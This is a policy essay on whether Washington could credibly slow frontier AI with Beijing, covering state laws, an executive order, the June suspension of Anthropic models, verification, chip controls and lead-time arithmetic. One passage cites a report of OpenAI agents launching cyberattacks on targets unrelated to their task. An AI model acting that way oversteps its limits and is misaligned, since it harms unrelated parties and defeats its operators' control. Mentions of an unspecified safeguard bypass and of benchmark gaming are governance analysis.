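New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article on the payments news site The Paypers. Illinois went further and became the first state to require audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors who visit every year would learn a lot about how laboratories work, and a future federal regulator could hire them. But Washington could not promise Beijing that state officials would enforce these laws,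 because a president does not command a state's attorney general.

The executive order asks for more sensitive information than the state laws do, but only from companies that volunteer it. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask about a model still in development, so officials might hear of it before training ends. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models.

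The NYU Stern Center argues that the order nevertheless builds the "scaffolding" for a mandatory system, because the government will have its own test of when a model has become dangerous. This is plausible for hacking, but an agreement on pacing would require officials to measure general progress, and a rival could not check the results of a classified test.

The White House accord covers more of the companies' internal work. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it with Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training as well as after release. An internal team is to check each company's controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and a committee of independent directors to make sure the company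 fixes any problems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The companies added deadlines in December. By the end of that month, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies' deadlines also don't limit how fast they can train their next models.

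### Eighteen days in June

The strongest evidence that Washington can control AI companies comes from an episode that none of these instruments provided for. It began in the spring, when officials became alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models. A draft executive order in May would have given the government 90 days' access to new models before their release to other partners. Trump was due to sign it late that month but held off after objections from the industry, including from former White House AI adviser David Sacks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted only 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days.

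Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

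Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether this was justified. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It thought that recalling models on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases if regulators applied the same standard to every company.

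Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem and said its unwillingness to address the government's concerns had damaged trust. Outsiders cannot easily judge between the government and Anthropic because the government did not publish its evidence.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. In return, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, though Lutnick did not explain this commitment in the letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls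 on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and the company said access would return the next day, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

On the day of the second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", and the administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system for new models and that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

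### A letter can stop a release, but can it stop training?

The June episode showed that the government can act quickly. The administration used powers it already claimed to have and did not wait for Congress. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). One company complied with an order it thought was mistaken, and a second accepted a request it disliked.

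However, the legal basis was weak. Commerce often sends private letters telling a company that it needs an export licence, usually for sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new legal claims in the letter, that an AI model is itself a controlled item and that using the model over the internet is an export.

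The second claim contradicts three of the department's own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies still rely on. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

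Export controls are harder to apply to training. They cover sending a controlled item abroad, giving a foreign person access to it, or transferring it within a country. A company that trained a stronger model in Texas with American staff and kept it in-house might do none of these things. The June letter did affect development by keeping Anthropic's foreign employees away from the two models, and a long ban like that could slow a laboratory with many foreign researchers. But the second letter lifted the ban for Mythos 5 after two weeks, and Anthropic did not have to stop training other models during the episode.

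Power over release gives the government some leverage over development. Companies train models mainly to sell them, so refusing to approve any model trained too quickly would make such training less profitable. But this threat gets weaker as models become more useful inside the laboratory. If a company can use an unreleased model to build a better one, it gains from training even when it can't sell the result. The government might also want to use the model itself.

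The June method works only on models that stay on their developer's servers. Anthropic could turn Fable off because customers reached it over the internet. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model after publishing its weights, the files needed to run it.

A rival would learn only a limited amount from the episode because it could not tell why Washington had acted. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the administration was singling the company out. If the order was meant to punish one disliked company, it would be weak evidence that the government could restrain all AI companies for years.

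Secrecy weakens the evidence further, because Beijing can hardly count on rules it has not seen. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the president to release it. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, or whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

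### Why a company's promise is weak evidence

A company that slows down alone falls behind competitors that do not. A rival government knows this and will expect the company to break a promise to slow down when keeping it becomes expensive.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitments in its earlier safety policy to pause training unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety.

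This reasoning is respectable, and Gan's model of a leader that halts alone supports part of it, but it does little to reassure a rival. Anthropic talks about the dangers of AI more than most of its competitors, yet it decided that it could not stop alone. The organisers of November's statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited that decision as one of their reasons, but such criticism was evidently not enough to prevent the change.

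Simulation games suggest the same problem. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, run between 2020 and 2024, in which participants played governments and AI companies. Players running companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Deception was common even when players agreed to slow down. Cooperation usually came only when a government imposed it, by partnering with companies or taking them over. These findings are the recollections of the people who ran the games, and players with nothing at stake may cheat more readily than executives who could face prosecution, so the findings are at most a reason to check what companies do.

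The same doubts apply to the September accord. Its one advantage over Anthropic's old policy is that six companies made the same promises at the same time, so none has to act alone. If they also promised to train more slowly, each would have less reason to fear falling behind the others. But a company outside the accord could still train at full speed, and the signatories would have no legal remedy against a member that cheated.

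Anthropic's experience also supports the case for legislation. In its June statement, the company objected to the government's order but said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair statutory process. A company that would slow down if its competitors had to do the same may welcome a law that requires them to. However, Anthropic's support for a government power to block deployments does not show that it would accept a similar power over development.

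### What a rival would make of the odds

Suppose that Beijing puts the probability that Washington sincerely wants to slow down at 0.8, and the probability that it can make its companies obey at 0.6. If Beijing treats the two as independent, it expects American compliance with a probability of

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

In the simple game described earlier, a government with a domestic cost of 5 shows restraint only if it thinks its rival is more than 2/3 likely to do the same. Suppose that Beijing faces those payoffs too. At 0.48 it would keep racing, even though it thinks the American offer is probably sincere. If new laws and inspectors raised its estimate of American capacity to 0.9, the probability of compliance would rise to

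0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72,

which is enough.

With capacity at 0.6, even complete certainty about American intentions would give only 0.6, which is too low. A realignment that changed what Washington wanted, but not its control over companies, would therefore fail to persuade Beijing in this example. If sincerity stayed at 0.8, capacity would have to exceed about 0.83.

The two estimates may not be independent. A government that means to slow down has more reason to build the tools for it, which would raise the probability of compliance above 0.48. But a government with other aims could also build them. Executive Order 14409, for instance, gives the NSA an early look at powerful models, and its stated purpose is to strengthen America's "global AI dominance". The conclusion holds whether or not the estimates are independent. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the probability that Washington is both sincere and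 capable is between 0.4 and 0.6, and that whole range is too low. If they are 0.8 and 0.9, the probability is between 0.7 and 0.8, and that whole range is high enough.

Raising capacity to 0.9 would be difficult because a failure in any one of the six parts described above can make the whole system fail. If each part independently had a 92 percent chance of working, all six would work only about 61 percent of the time. To reach 90 percent, each would need to be more than 98 percent reliable. On the evidence so far, the weakest parts are the legal authority over training and the coverage of government projects, where American law offers almost nothing.

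US oversight of AI is not very durable either. Trump abolished one system of federal oversight in January 2025 and created another 17 months later. The administration has also tried to override state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order directed White House advisers to seek federal legislation that would do this (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The White House renewed the effort in the spring of 2026 with a legislative framework that would leave states some powers, such as zoning. A commentator in City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, thought Congress was unlikely to pass any new AI law given the public backlash. That would protect the state laws but leave the federal government without an AI statute of its own.

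### How governments could lose the power to restrain AI

A government that does nothing now may find it harder to restrain AI companies later. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development, describes 15 ways states could lose the ability to restrain that development. They fall into four groups: governments could lose track of AI chips, limits on training could stop working, someone could build a catastrophically dangerous model, or restraint could become politically impossible.

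The kind of restraint he has in mind depends on controlling the chips. A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors know where to look. But smuggled chips leave few records, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. A government that expected a ban might also stockpile chips.

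The important figure is the number of chips that escape tracking, not the share that inspectors find. If the world had 20 million AI chips and inspectors tracked 99 percent of them, the remaining 200,000 would be more than the 10,000 to 100,000 that Barnett says a frontier model may need. Their owners would have to bring them together or train one model across many sites, a method called distributed training. Both frontier companies and smaller groups are publishing research on how to do this efficiently.

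The spread of chips would weaken the US government's control over its own companies too, since a company that faced limits at home could try to train AI abroad. Barnett recommends selling small buyers cloud access to chips instead of the chips themselves. He would also require new chips to report their location continuously and to stop working if someone disabled the tracker. Both measures could cost chipmakers sales, so this is one place where company influence and the spread of hardware reinforce each other.

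Barnett expects AI companies to become richer and more powerful and to use that power against restraint. Their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from building it. Companies might also use their own systems to sway the public. Barnett cites one case where an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that set out to discredit critics. Recent American law offers milder examples of companies getting their way, such as the cut in early access from 90 days to 30. California's legislation also lost its outside audits in 2025, but Illinois required them a year later.

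That reversal fits Barnett's ranking. He classes company influence as reversible, the spread of chips as difficult to reverse, and new training methods and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so his case for acting early rests more on caution than on evidence that little time is left.

A student essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), is more hopeful about what governments can do now. It contrasts AI with American tariffs on China, which failed to discipline companies partly because they moved their supply chains to Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. The tariffs covered some 50,000 exporters, while frontier AI involves about two dozen laboratories in the two countries, and officials can summon their chief executives by name. Anthropic's quick compliance in June supports this. But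 the essay expects the advantage to fade as commercial networks grow and powerful downloadable models spread.

The order of events matters because a new coalition could end the companies' influence over Congress in a single election, but it could not recall the chips they had sold or the methods they had published before then. Chip tracking and reporting rules don't require an agreement with China, and Congress could pass them before anyone decides whether to slow AI development.

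## What can a government offer without giving up the race?

A government that could bind its AI companies would still have to decide what to promise its rival. The promise has to slow frontier AI enough to matter, but not so much that a cheating rival could pull ahead unnoticed. The American lead is only months, so Washington can't give up much before it knows how Beijing will respond.

### The terms of an offer

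A government offering conditional restraint has to specify what the offer limits, how long the limit lasts, how each side checks the other, and what would make either side resume racing. It also has to decide what to keep in reserve.

Governments could cap the compute used in a training run, the ability of the finished model, or the construction of data centres. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres they may build. It argues that even this coarse agreement would cause a significant delay, because using AI to build better AI requires huge additions of capacity. A rival could check construction by satellite. But developers could keep training models in existing data centres, with better methods each year.

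With a fixed end date, both sides know how much they are risking, though a government could spend the time preparing to speed up development once the limit expires. A limit that lasts until developers meet a safety condition ties the slowdown to its purpose, but the two governments would have to agree on when developers had met it. Short terms that both sides can renew are a reasonable compromise.

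The trigger for resuming the race is also hard to set. If Washington resumed racing over every late report, the agreement would soon end, but if it waited for proof of a finished secret model, it would act too late. Governments could match the response to the severity of the violation. For example, if China kept inspectors out of one data centre for a month, Washington might go from half speed to three-quarters speed until the inspectors got in.

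The reserve consists mainly of chips, security and people. A laboratory that trains less can use its chips to serve customers or study safety, so they stay powered and staffed and can quickly return to training. It also has to protect its models and methods from spies, because theft could erase the lead without any violation that inspectors would see. And it has to keep its best researchers, who might otherwise leave for a country that was still racing.

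### Starting with a small step

Negotiating all these terms could take years. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood described a way to begin without a treaty, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession, makes it on schedule even if its opponent has promised nothing, and invites a response. If the opponent reciprocates, the next concession is larger. If the opponent takes advantage, the first side retaliates just enough to restore the balance and can try again later. Osgood wanted the concessions to be easy to verify and spread across different issues. He thought the United States could safely make them because it would keep its nuclear weapons throughout.

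The leader in AI has no equally safe reserve. In 1962, a government could make a conciliatory gesture and leave its missiles in place, but every month of slower training uses up some of the AI leader's lead. If Washington would risk at most a month and a half of its lead, and each step used up half a month, it could take only three steps without a response from the other side.

Anthropic took steps of roughly this kind in November. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It is also delaying the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. These steps are small, public and tied to dates, as Osgood advised, but they seem aimed more at lawmakers and other American companies than at Beijing. Anthropic's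 shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not see the steps as a large sacrifice, and a rival looking for a costly signal may not either.

A government could take some steps while giving up almost none of its lead. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recommends that both countries publish their research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) and on keeping control of those systems. It suggests that the United States might want to publish even if China did not, since Chinese models that were easier to control would be safer for everyone. It also proposes a hotline for urgent AI dangers and a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require both countries to slow down. Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps towards an incident hotline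 with China. Neither side gives anything up by agreeing to a hotline, so an agreement is easy to reach but is weak evidence that either would slow down.

### What the current proposals ask for

Amodei called for pacing AI development in September because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to its task. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits with their governments' help, and that those governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

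OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that each laboratory would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

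Other proposals start with governments. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress in order to get a deal that slows both countries. Sheehan, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, and suggests that each country improve its own safety work while exchanging information. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement to cap the compute in each training run, and Barnett based his own analysis on that proposal. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact"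 on AI.

| Proposal | What would change | Does it depend on China? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | How fast American laboratories improve their models, and later Chinese ones if possible | The early steps do not |
| Altman and Brockman | How far models may exceed human ability | Yes, if Chinese laboratories are to count among those that agree |
| Goldstein and Salib | The pace of development in both countries | Yes, and Washington would threaten to throttle China if it refused |
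| Sheehan | How well each country tests and safeguards its own models | No |
| Scher and colleagues | The size of training runs, the location of chips and some kinds of research | Yes, and each side would verify the other |
| Manchester Compact | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | Yes, if it is to cover the second AI power |

Only some of these offers would slow frontier AI development. Sheehan's plan and the Manchester Compact could leave both countries training at full speed, but with better tests and more warning of accidents. That would make them easier to accept, and the information they produced could later help a government decide whether a stricter deal was safe.

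### A limit on ability needs a measure

Altman and Brockman's plan requires a measure of ability that all competitors would accept. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is, after pretraining, about the next fragment of a text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

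The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores as losses, which are logarithms of perplexity. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small differences in loss can matter a lot. Under Pachocki's plan, laboratories would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

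According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks, which he says are open to interpretation and can be gamed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that laboratories can game perplexity too. Each laboratory also tests its models on its own private code, so nobody can compare the scores.

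Kaplan's most serious objection is that perplexity misses what models learn after pretraining. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but on Anthropic's internal index of ability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. Kaplan expects that if a deal capped only pretraining, laboratories would do more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. He warns that this "may be a more dangerous path".

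The problem of comparing scores looks solvable. An outside body could run every laboratory's models on a secret set of test texts, if the laboratories gave it access. But a score taken right after pretraining could not reveal a difference like the one between GPT-4o and o1. Kaplan would use several measures at once, along with evaluators inside the laboratories. Under a deal with China on those terms, outsiders would closely observe each country's most secret work. The Rupture Brief points out that Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier.

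### Should chip controls be part of the bargain?

Amodei would slow American laboratories while denying China powerful chips. Amodei's September essay, Stan reported, also asked Washington to stop selling China chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains the reasoning. If AI that builds its own successors is powerful and dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States cannot safely limit itself unless China slows down too.

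Controls that apply whether or not China slows down make sense as a way to protect a lead, but they give Beijing little reason to agree to a slowdown. Goldstein and Salib would make throttling a bargaining tool, so that Beijing could avoid it by accepting a mutual slowdown. The threat can work only if Beijing believes that Washington would carry it out if China refused and hold back if China complied.

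Sheehan opposes any such trade. He thinks AI safety is too complex for a country to do well as a half-hearted concession, and says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want looser chip controls. His argument is convincing for work such as testing models for dangerous abilities, which a reluctant government could do without real effort. It is weaker for a cap on training compute, because inspectors can count chips whether or not the owner cares about safety.

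The strength of the threat depends on how many chips China can make itself. Rhodium Group estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030 under a transactional policy, which lets Chinese companies rent American compute remotely, and under strict enforcement of controls.

| China's own chip production | Transactional policy | Strict controls |
|---|---|---|
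| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

Strict controls more than triple the American advantage if China's production grows slowly, but raise it by only about two-thirds if production grows quickly. Washington would therefore do better to threaten strict controls early.

Washington also has to choose a reward it can take back. It cannot recall chips after selling them. Rented computing time would be safer to offer, because an American company could cut off a Chinese customer within hours if Beijing broke the agreement. In November, the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American compute in overseas data centres, so reopening that access under supervision would be a real concession.

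### What inspectors could see

Inspectors would find it easiest to monitor large clusters of chips. As Barnett outlines the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, new chips would go only to monitored data centres. Devices would check that nobody used the chips for forbidden training, but small or narrow training runs could continue. If the two sides did not trust the devices, they could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm that they were off. That would be far more certain, but nobody could use the chips to serve customers.

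josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, distinguishes verification methods that one country can use alone from those that need cooperation. A country can find a large data centre with satellites and estimate its power consumption without asking permission. To learn what the chips are doing, it needs access. Even then, it may struggle to tell training from ordinary use, because a model in reinforcement learning generates huge numbers of answers, much as it does when it serves customers. A deal that policed only pretraining would miss the very work that Kaplan expects to grow.

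Better algorithms are much harder to police, since researchers can develop them in small experiments and remember them. To hold AI ability constant, a compute cap would have to fall by about 9 percent a month at the slowest rate of algorithmic improvement Barnett cites (threefold a year) and by about 29 percent a month at the fastest (sixtyfold a year). Two governments that revised the cap only once a year could not keep up. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly, but researchers could move to a country that refused to take part.

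A country could also train a model at an undeclared site. Barnett thinks relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a rival might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme. That clue would become less useful as AI took over more of the research. Governments could make it harder to train a model across many small sites by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic, though a capable adversary might be able to disguise the traffic.

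Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. With access similar to an employee's, they could examine how a company trains its models and see much that chip counts would miss. Evaluators who report to Americans would do little to reassure Beijing, but any that Beijing trusted could also learn American methods. Both governments might accept a jointly chosen team that could report violations but not technical details. Without such a team, a prudent government would offer to limit things that its rival can count, such as training compute at declared sites, and would keep enough of its lead to withstand unexpected advances in algorithms.

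### The price in months

A slowdown has a simple price if the rival keeps its pace. If the leader runs at a fraction *f* of full speed for *T* months, it loses

(1 − *f*)*T* months of lead.

Half speed for four months therefore costs two months. The table applies the formula to leads of three months and eight months.

| Unilateral slowdown | Cost | Left of a three-month lead | Left of an eight-month lead |
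|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt for six weeks | 1.4 months | 1.6 months | 6.6 months |
| Half speed for four months | 2 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| 80 percent speed for a year | 2.4 months | 0.6 months | 5.6 months |
| Half speed for a year | 6 months | None, and the rival leads by 3 months | 2 months |

Speed here means the rate of progress, not the amount of compute. A laboratory that halved its training compute would probably slow down by less than half, because its methods would keep improving.

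Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. His argument holds for long pauses but not for short slowdowns. If the United States delayed its own progress by the year that Amodei would like and China kept its pace, the delay would exceed every recent estimate of the US lead, but the United States would still be ahead after a six-week halt.

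The leader loses less of its lead if the rival slows down too, whether by agreement or because it lacks chips. If the leader runs at a fraction *f* of its former speed for *T* months while the rival runs at a fraction *r* of its own, the leader loses (*r* − *f*)*T* months. For example, if chip controls held China to three-quarters speed, the United States would lose three months by running at half speed for a year, instead of six. If China matched the American slowdown exactly, the United States would lose none of its lead.

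Even without a deal, an American slowdown would probably slow Chinese laboratories somewhat, because they learn from American ones. In Gan's illustration, a leader loses half a month of its lead for each month it stops, so a six-month lead lasts a year.

A conditional offer limits the loss further, because the leader speeds up again once it catches the rival cheating. If it takes *D* months to notice the cheating and *R* months to return to full speed, the leader loses (1 − *f*)(*D* + *R*) months, however long the agreement was meant to last. For example, a leader at half speed that needed two months to notice and one month to recover would lose a month and a half. If Washington had a three-month lead and wanted to keep at least one month of it, it could tolerate a total delay (*D* + *R*) of four months at half speed, but only two months if it stopped completely. Better inspections would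 shorten *D*, and a well-kept reserve of chips and staff would shorten *R*, so either would let Washington offer a deeper slowdown at the same risk.

### How long is the American lead?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to calculate that China's best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers.

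Other measures give longer leads. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and in the spring the Commerce Department put DeepSeek about eight months behind. These estimates cover different models, skills and dates, so they do not show that China has since narrowed the gap by five months.

The three-month figure is an imperfect measure of the national lead because it covers only publicly available models. American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, and the US government has itself delayed some releases. Chinese laboratories may also have better models than the ones they release. If Washington told its companies to hold finished models back for longer, the public gap would shrink even though American laboratories were as far ahead as before. An agreement that used this gap as a trigger could therefore restart the race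 needlessly.

Benchmarks may also overstate how close a follower is to the leader. US officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. A model trained this way might match the American model's scores even if its makers could not build the next model on their own. Benchmarks also don't measure the American advantage in chips, which Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* treats separately from the lead in model intelligence.

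Washington knows more than the public about American laboratories but less than it would like about Chinese ones. Until it has better information, it would be sensible to plan the first step around a lead of three months. If the lead were actually eight months, the first step would only be smaller than necessary. But if Washington planned around eight months and the lead was three, it could lose the lead.

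### Do safety measures cost the lead?

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that safety rules cost too little to matter in the race. He considers rules that make companies publish safety policies, test models for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. He guessed that the tests might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a very large model. People who worked at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would matter more, and suggested a total of about 1 percent of training costs. Outside audits and chip tracking might add another 1 percent. Together, these costs would reduce an American advantage of 10 times China's compute to about 9.8 times.

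Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years of lead. If equal multiples of compute are worth equal amounts of time, safety rules that raise costs by 2 percent would shorten the lead by only three to six days. Selling China advanced chips, which he says could reduce the American advantage to about twofold, would shorten the lead by roughly 8 to 17 months. The measured gap between the two countries' models is shorter than his conversion implies, probably because knowledge spreads, so all these figures may be too high. But selling the chips would still shorten the lead far more than the safety rules would.

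Some safety measures might even lengthen the lead. Alexander points out that rules to secure unreleased models also make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them, and that chip tracking would help stop smuggling. He accepts that his cost estimate could be ten times too low and that there might be ten such measures. If both were true, the measures would together double the cost of training, which by his conversion would mean a delay of about four to seven months.

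This argument is strong for testing and disclosure, but it doesn't cover a deliberate slowdown. Alexander wrote before the pacing proposals of 2026, and he notes that most people who want a pause want China to join it. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is much longer than the few days companies would lose under Alexander's rules. But they would lose less than the full 60 to 90 days, because they could keep using older models for research while they waited.

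People who expect leads to compound think that even a short slowdown could set the leader back significantly. Compounding would increase the amount of progress that each month of a lead represents. If AI doubled the speed of research, a two-month lead would cover as much progress as a four-month lead does today. But a slowdown would still take the same number of months off the lead, as long as it reduced the leader's speed by the same fraction.

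The same acceleration would also make a slowdown more valuable for safety, because without one researchers would have less time to study each generation of models. Compounding is therefore a better argument against slowing down alone than against slowing down together. If the two countries slowed equally, the leader would stay just as many months ahead, and both would reach the most dangerous stage later.

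Washington could adopt testing, better security and chip tracking immediately, because their benefits would outweigh their small drawbacks even if China did nothing. It could also announce a slowdown of a few weeks as a first step. Any longer slowdown should depend on how China responded.

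## Does opposition at home strengthen or weaken a negotiator?

If Americans turn against AI while their president is bargaining with Beijing, their opposition could make it easier for the president to refuse bad terms. It could also persuade Beijing that voters will slow American AI labs anyway, so China doesn't need to offer anything in return. Which effect is stronger depends largely on what voters demand.

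### Holding out and waiting

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that a negotiator can gain from being unable to make concessions. One of his examples is a union that wants a wage of $2 and expects the company to offer $1.60. Before the talks, union officials convince the members that the company can afford $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would accept much less. The officials then can't settle for less without losing their positions or their control of the members. Once the company sees this, it must choose between paying and facing a strike. Governments can use a law or public opinion in the same way. During the Panama Canal talks, as Putnam recounts, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

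Scholars call this idea the Schelling conjecture. Applied to AI, it suggests that an American negotiator could tell Beijing that Congress would reject any slowdown without inspectors in Chinese data centres. If Beijing believed this and wanted the slowdown enough, it would accept the inspectors.

The opposite prediction is that opposition at home weakens a negotiator by giving the rival a reason to wait. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models cooperation in two stages, in which states bargain over the terms of an agreement and then enforce it. If they expect to deal with each other for many years, enforcement gets easier, because a cheat can expect years of retaliation. But bargaining gets harder, because both sides have more reason to hold out for better terms when they will have to live with them for years. A Chinese government that watched data centre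 bans spread across America would have a further reason to hold out, since the next election might bring American restraint without any Chinese concessions.

Schelling's union is strong because its members are willing to strike. If they could not afford a strike, they would get a worse deal however angry they were. In an AI negotiation, the equivalent of a strike is continuing to race. Hawks who would rather race than accept weak inspections strengthen an American negotiator in the way Schelling described. Voters who can't stand the race weaken the negotiator, because they make it painful for the president to walk away without a deal. In Putnam's terms, the worse it would be to fail to agree, the larger the win-set, and a larger win-set lets the other side push for better terms.

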